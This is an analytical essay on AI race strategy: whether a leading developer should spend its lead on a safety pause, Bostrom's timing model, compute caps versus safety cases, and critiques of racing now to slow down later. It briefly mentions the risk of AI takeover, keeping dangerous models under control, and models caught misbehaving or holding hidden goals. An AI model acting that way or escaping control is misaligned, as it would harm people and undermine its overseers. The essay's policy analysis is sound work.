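Suppose a leader is six months ahead and needs 12 more months at full speed to build AI that could take over safety research. Its rival keeps a constant speed, copies nothing and reaches the same point in month 18. Suppose also that a month of safety research is worth one unit with today's AI and five units at that threshold, rising steadily in between. A leader that never slowed would do 36 units of safety work on the way there. If it spends its whole lead, it does more:

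| How it spends the lead | Schedule | Extra safety work | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Stops for 6 months, then runs at full speed for 12 | 6 units | Today's models can teach researchers what they need to know |
| As a slower pace | Half speed for 12 months, then full speed for 6 | 12 units | The company can measure its own speed and hold to it |
| At the threshold | Full speed for 12 months, then stops for 6 | 30 units | The company notices the threshold, and is still ahead, in control and willing to stop |

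In all three cases, the rival catches up in month 18. Pausing late produces five times as much extra work as stopping at once, but only if the pause happens. If the chance of that is below 40%, the slower pace produces more extra work on average than planning a late pause, and below 20%, so does an immediate stop. These cut-offs depend heavily on how useful AI becomes. If safety research at the threshold is only twice as productive as it is today, the late pause must be more than about 62% likely to beat the slower pace.

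Slowing to half speed also leaves the company the option of a full stop later. After six months at that pace, it has used three months of its lead and can use the other three to stop completely. A company that waits to slow down still has its whole lead, but it then has to keep its most dangerous AI under control for six months while studying it.

### Bostrom's answer: hurry, then pause briefly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumed that a successful superintelligence could cure ageing and most disease. He counted only the interests of people alive now.

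In his basic model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Their yearly risk of death is therefore *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. A failed launch kills everyone. The chance of failure starts at *p*₀ and falls as safety work removes a share *g* of the remaining risk each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

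*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay if this is negative. For a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives:

| Remaining risk removed each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months |

The model allows a launch while the danger is still high. Any delay ends once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the risk was at the start. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, that threshold is about 3.4%. If it removes a tenth, the threshold is almost 19%, because by then more people would die of other causes during the wait than further safety work would save. Someone who cares about future generations wouldn't accept that much risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a few years' delay would affect them very little.

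Bostrom then let the speed of safety research vary. He expected a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the finished system and use it in their work. In his examples, safety work then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. He also added a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after a successful launch, and some aversion to risk.

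Suppose the system is five years away, and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until then. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best pause at 3.6 months after the system exists. At 50% the best pause is 1.3 years, and at 80% it is three years. However, 3.6 months is the 0.3 years that Bostrom chose for the first burst of safety progress, and 1.3 years is when the second burst ends. The model gives a good reason to end the pause when safety progress slows down, but a company can't use it to predict when that will be.

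If developers could also choose how quickly to reach that point, the best course in the model would often be to hurry. Bostrom summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same example with a 20% risk, developers would skip all five years of preparation and then pause for 1.3 years.

He didn't think the model justified any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. People who see an early pause achieve nothing may refuse a later one, and chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous jump afterwards. He found it relatively attractive for a leader to pause by using up its own lead, because this needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thought any current lead was only a few months. That might be long enough for the 3.6-month pause, but not for the longer pauses that are best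 in his model when the danger is greater.

### Ending a pause by date or by test

A pause that lasts until the lead runs out has a rough end date, which depends on how fast the company's rivals progress. Investors and staff can plan for that date, and nobody has to fear that a brief pause will become permanent. But the date doesn't depend on whether the company's AI is safe. If the company finds a serious fault two weeks before a rival catches up, the pause will end then even if the fault hasn't been fixed.

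If the test is good, a pause that lasts until the AI passes a safety test ends when there is evidence that the system is safe enough. Bostrom compared such a rule with a delay fixed in advance. In his model, developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 10% risk of catastrophe fails one test in ten, and one with an 80% risk fails four in five. Developers can therefore identify a very dangerous system fairly quickly, but the tests are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing still works better than the fixed delay, because developers launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

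Any test for resuming development has to be possible to pass, and someone has to be able to wait until it is passed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposed a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. Plan A takes a similar approach once AI is as capable as the best human experts. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the plan lets that pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

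Carlsmith explained why such a pause is much harder to run than a simple stop. He distinguished "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. Inspectors can enforce a halt by looking for large computers in operation. To approve a new model, they would have to examine how it was built, and rival countries may be unwilling to share that information. Carlsmith also expected algorithm research to be harder to stop than chip use. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement becomes more dangerous, so a halt with no end date may not last.

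Another risk is that nobody ever decides the AI is safe enough. Bostrom compared this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Competition would probably keep a single company from delaying indefinitely, but a body that controlled AI everywhere could wait as long as it liked.

A company that pauses alone can resume early if it meets a test, as under Anthropic's 2026 policy. If it still hasn't met the test when its lead runs out, it has to resume or lose first place. Making every developer wait until it meets the test requires an agreement or a law.

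### A cap on computing power or a safety case

A government could slow its own companies by capping the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable. Or it could ask each company for a safety case, an argument with evidence that its AI won't cause a catastrophe. A company with a good safety case could go faster.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred safety cases to a fixed cap, if regulators could run them well, mainly because a cap adds most of its delay while AI is less capable. For example, AI might take 12 months to go from automating coding to automating all AI research, and two more to reach superintelligence. A cap that halved the speed throughout would add 12 months to the first stage but only two to the second, when the group thinks extra time is worth more. Safety cases also give a company a reason to withdraw a model it catches misbehaving, whereas a cap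 only makes it train the next one more slowly.

By the end of November, Westover was arguing on the group's blog that safety cases were the wrong tool for now. He objected that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve reckless companies. Rules that only block dangerous releases would also do nothing about the risk that someone steals a model or the method for training it, and might discourage companies from running tests that could reveal a problem.

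The two positions are compatible, since the group had said in August that safety cases would take more preparation. Westover still wanted governments to develop a science of risk assessment and use it later. His interim options included limiting the computing power used for AI research and banning the use of models less than six months old in that research. Both are crude, but an auditor can count chips or check a model's age without first determining how dangerous the model is.

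Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out a detailed cap on the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company uses about 66% of its computing power for capabilities. They roughly estimated that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They thought this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more lasting.

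The proposal has two weak points. The first is that a cap on a share of computing power loosens in absolute terms as companies buy more chips. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, 15% of it would match the original 66% after about 16 months. Westover's version avoids this by fixing the amount, for example at 10% of what the company spent at the end of 2026. The second is deciding which work counts toward the cap. Larsen and Dean include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, so some useful alignment research would compete with ordinary product development for the 15%. In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could limit errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21% on capped work.

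A waiting period for new models slows research later than a cap on research compute does. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but preferred to combine the two. The cap would slow companies at once, and the waiting period would have more effect as AI took over more of the research. Combining them would partly answer the August objection, because the extra time would no longer come almost entirely at the start.

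In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan questioned whether the computing power for safety has to come from capabilities research. In Gan's model, a company can instead use computing power that would have served customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. When most of the safety work came early, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous case. Both results were within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research.

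Gan's approach is nearly the reverse of the AI Futures Project's plan, which moves computing power *towards* customers. It would suit a company with no lead, since it doesn't require slowing down. But it works only if more computing power can produce the missing safety knowledge in the time available, and extra chips do little to speed up research whose steps must be done in order.

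## Whether planning to slow down later justifies racing now

Several plans ask a careful developer to get ahead now so that it can slow down later. Critics object that this permits any amount of racing today in return for caution that may never come. A company that sincerely meant to stop near the danger point would behave for years like one that never meant to stop. Both would hire the best researchers, buy as many chips as they could and keep training bigger models. By the time anyone could tell them apart, both would have helped bring dangerous AI close.

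This objection doesn't apply to some plans. Karnofsky's Magma already has its lead when the scenario begins, and the 2026 proposals for waiting periods and shared limits don't need anyone to be ahead. But Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build up a two-year lead, Clymer told his version of Magma to advance about as fast as it could until AI was speeding up research, and Anthropic's race to the top depends on staying at the frontier. Supporters of these three approaches have to show that being ahead justifies the racing it requires.

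The objection combines five claims, and some are much stronger than others:

- Every developer can use the argument, including the careless ones.
- Getting ahead makes rivals go faster, which leaves everyone less time.
- The leader won't slow down when the moment comes.
- Other countries will answer a bid for dominance by racing harder or by sabotage.
- The lead will be too short to matter.

### Why a careful company might want to be in front

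The usual defence of racing now is that some company is going to lead, so it should be a careful one. Defenders add that a leading company can influence laws and other companies' habits, as Anthropic did with its safety policy, and that safety researchers need powerful models to study.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the point about powerful models seriously but think it applies to only part of the danger. A better model won't do much to speed up a parliament, or a negotiation between the United States and China on avoiding a war over AI.

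Another defence, which underlies most plans to spend a lead, is that if a developer can slow down by only a limited amount, it may do best to save that amount until AI is more advanced. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, put this in terms of a "slowing budget". She found the argument plausible but thought it could go either way, and knew of no decisive analysis.

Her main complaint was that people worried about AI had barely considered slowing it down. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet they called it unrealistic to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She listed valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, such as human cloning and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year.

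Grace also questioned whether a rival's progress is a reason to race at all. In her version of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player with more weapons takes the other's ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. A player can now expect these results:

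| | The rival builds | The rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| The player builds | −6 | −1 |
| The player doesn't build | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best choice is now to do whatever the rival does, but that depends on the chance of disaster. If the chance is below 45%, each player should build regardless of what the rival does, and if it is above 90%, neither should build.

These cut-offs treat extinction as no worse than losing ten units to the rival. If extinction were ten times worse, building alone would be worthwhile only at risks below about 8%. But a player certain that the rival would build should still build at any risk up to 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. So whether a developer should build depends heavily on how sure it is that its rivals will race whatever it does.

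Even that certainty may not be enough to justify racing. Grace built a more detailed model in which a company divides its effort between safety and speed, and found a case where the company should choose safety even though its rival cared only about speed. Working only on safety cut the company's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but the rival got half the benefit of that work, and making the rival safer was worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace warned that the model was flawed and sensitive to its assumptions. The result also depends on the rival actually using the company's safety work.

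### An argument that anyone can use

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about the dangers of AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a more safety-conscious company. The hope for a careful leader has therefore helped to create three leading, competing companies. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five have the same reason to race.

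Good intentions are not enough, because responsible developers will still disagree about what is safe, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If any one developer can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse".

The best reply is that an argument can be true when an honest company makes it, even if a dishonest one can repeat it. Outsiders then need evidence that would be hard to fake. A careful company could support laws that bind it, let inspectors in, and say beforehand what would make it stop. Anthropic has done some of this by supporting California's safety law and committing to embedded evaluators, though in 2026 it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. OpenAI dropped its promise to help a careful rival that was about to succeed first.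 That promise was a particularly good test, because a company that only wants some careful company to lead should sometimes be willing to come second.

The claim is plainly true, so a company's description of its own motives is very weak evidence, though some companies may be right about themselves.

### Less time for everyone

Amodei accepts that a leader speeds up the field. How much this matters depends on which part of the timeline it shortens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the simplest version of the worry. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. They learn less from each generation, so they reach every new level of danger having done less safety work.

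Suppose a careful company gains a six-month lead by racing, but the competition brings dangerous AI nine months closer for everyone. Suppose also, as in the last section's example, that a month of safety research is worth one unit today and five units at the threshold where the company plans to pause. The six-month pause is worth 30 units. If the nine lost months would all have come early, they were worth nine units, and racing is the better choice if the company is more than 30% likely to take the pause. If the lost months are spread evenly over the whole period, they were worth 27 units, and the company has to be more than 90% likely to take it.

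Defenders reply that going faster now may mean going slower later. Grace mentions the possibility that money for chips grows by a certain amount each year, so using more of it now leaves less room for a sudden jump later. Some people defend the early scaling of language models this way, arguing that if developers had waited, they would have scaled up later with much better chips, and progress would have been more abrupt.

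But early success also attracts more money. The boom that followed ChatGPT paid for more chip production, so there was more hardware to use up. The speedup that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 also fits poorly with the hope that early speed would lead to more gradual progress later. We can't know what would have happened without ChatGPT, and another company might have released something similar a few months later. Still, the evidence favours the critics, especially when a company's advances are new and easy to see.

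### Would the leader really stop?

The reasons for racing remain when a company gets ahead. It can still say that a careless rival is close behind. Its models now earn more, so each month of delay costs it more revenue. Employees who would have argued for stopping may have left, and those who stayed may own valuable shares. A government that has told voters for years that it must beat China will find it hard to explain why the country should pause while it is winning.

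Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, worried that safety planning focuses too much on a responsible developer with a substantial lead. He thought it pretty plausible that a clear leader would be irresponsible, and imagined a company in which only ten people took misalignment seriously. They could use only safety measures that needed few resources and didn't get in anyone's way, because the company would cancel the rest. He sometimes imagined them having 3% of its computing power. One reader thought that was too generous and suggested about 0.3%. Another found it very hard to imagine any company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible, or perhaps even to one it considered responsible.

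OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power for aligning superintelligence, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 Fortune report that the company never fulfilled the promise. This is a discouraging precedent for plans to slow down later, because setting aside computing power should be much easier than halting the company's main work.

Governments may be no more willing than developers to spend a lead on safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States would use its lead to set up a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration had announced its aim of global dominance in AI but had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. In early 2025 it targeted for dismissal all federal employees still on probation, including most of the government's AI staff. Its later hotline with China and its accord on AI safety suggest that this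 attitude can change, but neither required the United States to give up any of its lead.

In theory, though, being ahead should make a developer more willing to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they are nearly level, both tend to race unless they consider a catastrophe far worse than losing. If one is well ahead, under some assumptions it pauses out of self-interest even though the other keeps racing.

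That supports the idea of spending a lead, but the country behind races partly because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", in which the leader has made its own project safer but its rival may still cause the catastrophe.

Defenders of these plans can point out that, since 2022, Anthropic has delayed releases for months and both Anthropic and OpenAI have paused training, though only for weeks. But no company has yet had a long, clear lead at the point where AI could take over safety research, so nobody has faced the exact choice these plans describe. Given this record, it is reasonable to expect a worried leader to give up several weeks of its lead, but there is little reason to count on six months.

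Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that much safety research tries to find out when AI has become dangerous, by testing its abilities or searching for hidden goals. Such research loses most of its value if the company can't stop when it gets a bad result.

### What other countries would do

The most developed argument about foreign reactions starts from the racers' own beliefs. In their view, the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

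- *War.* If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that country has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- *Loss of control.* The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, which is when developers would have the least time to learn how to control it.
- *Concentrated power.* Whoever controlled the AI would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign countries.

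The argument about war is the most damaging one for a plan to spend a lead. The United States won't keep its lead if China can steal American models, but China has more reason to attack if it can't. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this dilemma. China might not realise what is at stake, in which case the United States had no need to race. The United States might keep its project secret, but this is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. So a lead long enough to allow a long pause may also frighten a rival into attacking. Bauschard (2026) similarly writes in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

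Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would go to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over apparently harmless research. The danger would be greater if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, which is about when Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to pause. A pause might calm the rival, but only if the rival could verify it.

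A milder response is to race harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how this changes the calculation. They start with the racers' view, in which a country gets 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. They then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and that of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the advantage may not be decisive.

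Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint. However, if its rival races, a country still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing never does worse. The argument therefore depends on whether the country can influence its rival. If racing always made the rival race, holding back would be better as long as it persuaded the rival to hold back more than a third of the time.

Katzke and Futerman's example is more favourable to restraint, because it makes mutual restraint worth ten times as much as a mutual race. If we read their table as their text describes it, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. Both sets of numbers are only illustrations, but they show why the two papers put so much weight on verification, and why "they will race anyway" is the claim that racers most need to prove.

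The evidence for that claim is weak. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that the United States has let Nvidia ship advanced H200 chips to China. In a 2025 analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz relayed a journalist's criticism that a congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI without citing any evidence of a Chinese plan to gain a decisive advantage. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is good evidence that a big Chinese company wants to reach the frontier, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese government wants to use the technology to dominate the world.

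All of this applies mainly to countries. A company that gets a few months ahead of its American competitors may make them hurry, but that lead alone won't provoke a military attack.

### Can a short lead be enough?

If racing produced long leads, it should have done so by now. Companies have spent enormous sums since 2022, and the leader has changed several times. Yet the leading companies are still only months apart, and so are the United States and China. These leads are far shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted.

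Weak security is one reason a lead gained by racing may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a five-level security scale, on which only level 5 can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that any quick fix could get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. If a company builds a better model without improving its security, its rivals may steal the model.

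Even a real advantage may not bring the power that racers expect. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get what it wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI might let one country control another only if the first were many steps ahead, not one or two.

A lead can be too short for a developer to dominate its rival but long enough for useful safety work. If a few months wouldn't decide who rules the world, the leader loses less by giving them up. Doubting that a short lead would be decisive therefore weakens the case for gaining a lead but strengthens the case for spending an existing one on safety. Believing that it would be decisive is awkward for anyone who wants to race now and slow down later, because it makes each month of the lead harder to give up.

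Defenders can also reply that even a few months of lead may be very valuable once AI can do much of the safety research. The estimates behind this reply are guesses about AI that doesn't exist yet, and they cover how to use a lead rather than how to get one. They are enough to reject the claim that a short lead is useless, but not to justify years of racing in the hope of adding a month or two to it.

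### Closing the company as a warning

Some critics of racing want a frontier company to shut down instead. The company would announce that powerful AI could cause human extinction, that it doesn't know how to make the technology safe, and that it refuses to be responsible for that outcome.

Supporters of this proposal think companies are too quick to say that if they stopped, someone else would carry on. They expect governments would notice if a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars shut itself down because it feared killing everyone. Several developers have said they might prefer to slow down if their competitors weren't racing, and if one of them stopped, the others would have some evidence that coordination was possible. Supporters admit that stopping probably wouldn't bring about good regulation by itself, but they think it has a better chance than racing while doing a little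 safety research.

An obvious objection to shutting down is that the company could no longer do safety research. Supporters reply that plenty of this research doesn't need the newest models, and that researchers could negotiate access to other companies' models. As a compromise, they suggest the company keep operating but spend its entire budget on safety research and coordination until the money runs out. This resembles the *AI 2040* roadmap's option of letting rivals overtake.

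Other critics doubt that the public would believe the announcement. If a struggling company closed, people would assume that it had run out of money and found a noble excuse, or that the AI bubble was bursting. Perhaps only OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid that suspicion, since investors value both so highly, but they seem unlikely to close. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation may allow it to put its mission ahead of profit, but it now has public shareholders who bought shares expecting it to grow.

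The biggest problem with closing the company is that it is hard to reverse. Rivals would offer jobs to its researchers within days, and somebody would buy its chips. If nobody heeded the warning, the company would have lost its influence and the race might hardly have slowed. Irving's limited pause would test how rivals respond while leaving the company able to resume, but it would be a weaker signal because the company could resume.

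Events in 2026 give the proposal a little support. Several rival executives endorsed Amodei's call for pacing before Anthropic had given up much, so people in the industry listen to a leading company's warnings. The support is limited because endorsing a slowdown is much easier than joining one.

Supporters of closing also ask under what conditions a company that wouldn't shut down now would do so, and how anyone would know those conditions had arrived. This is useful to ask even for people who don't think the company should close now. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if AI couldn't be built safely leaves that question open.
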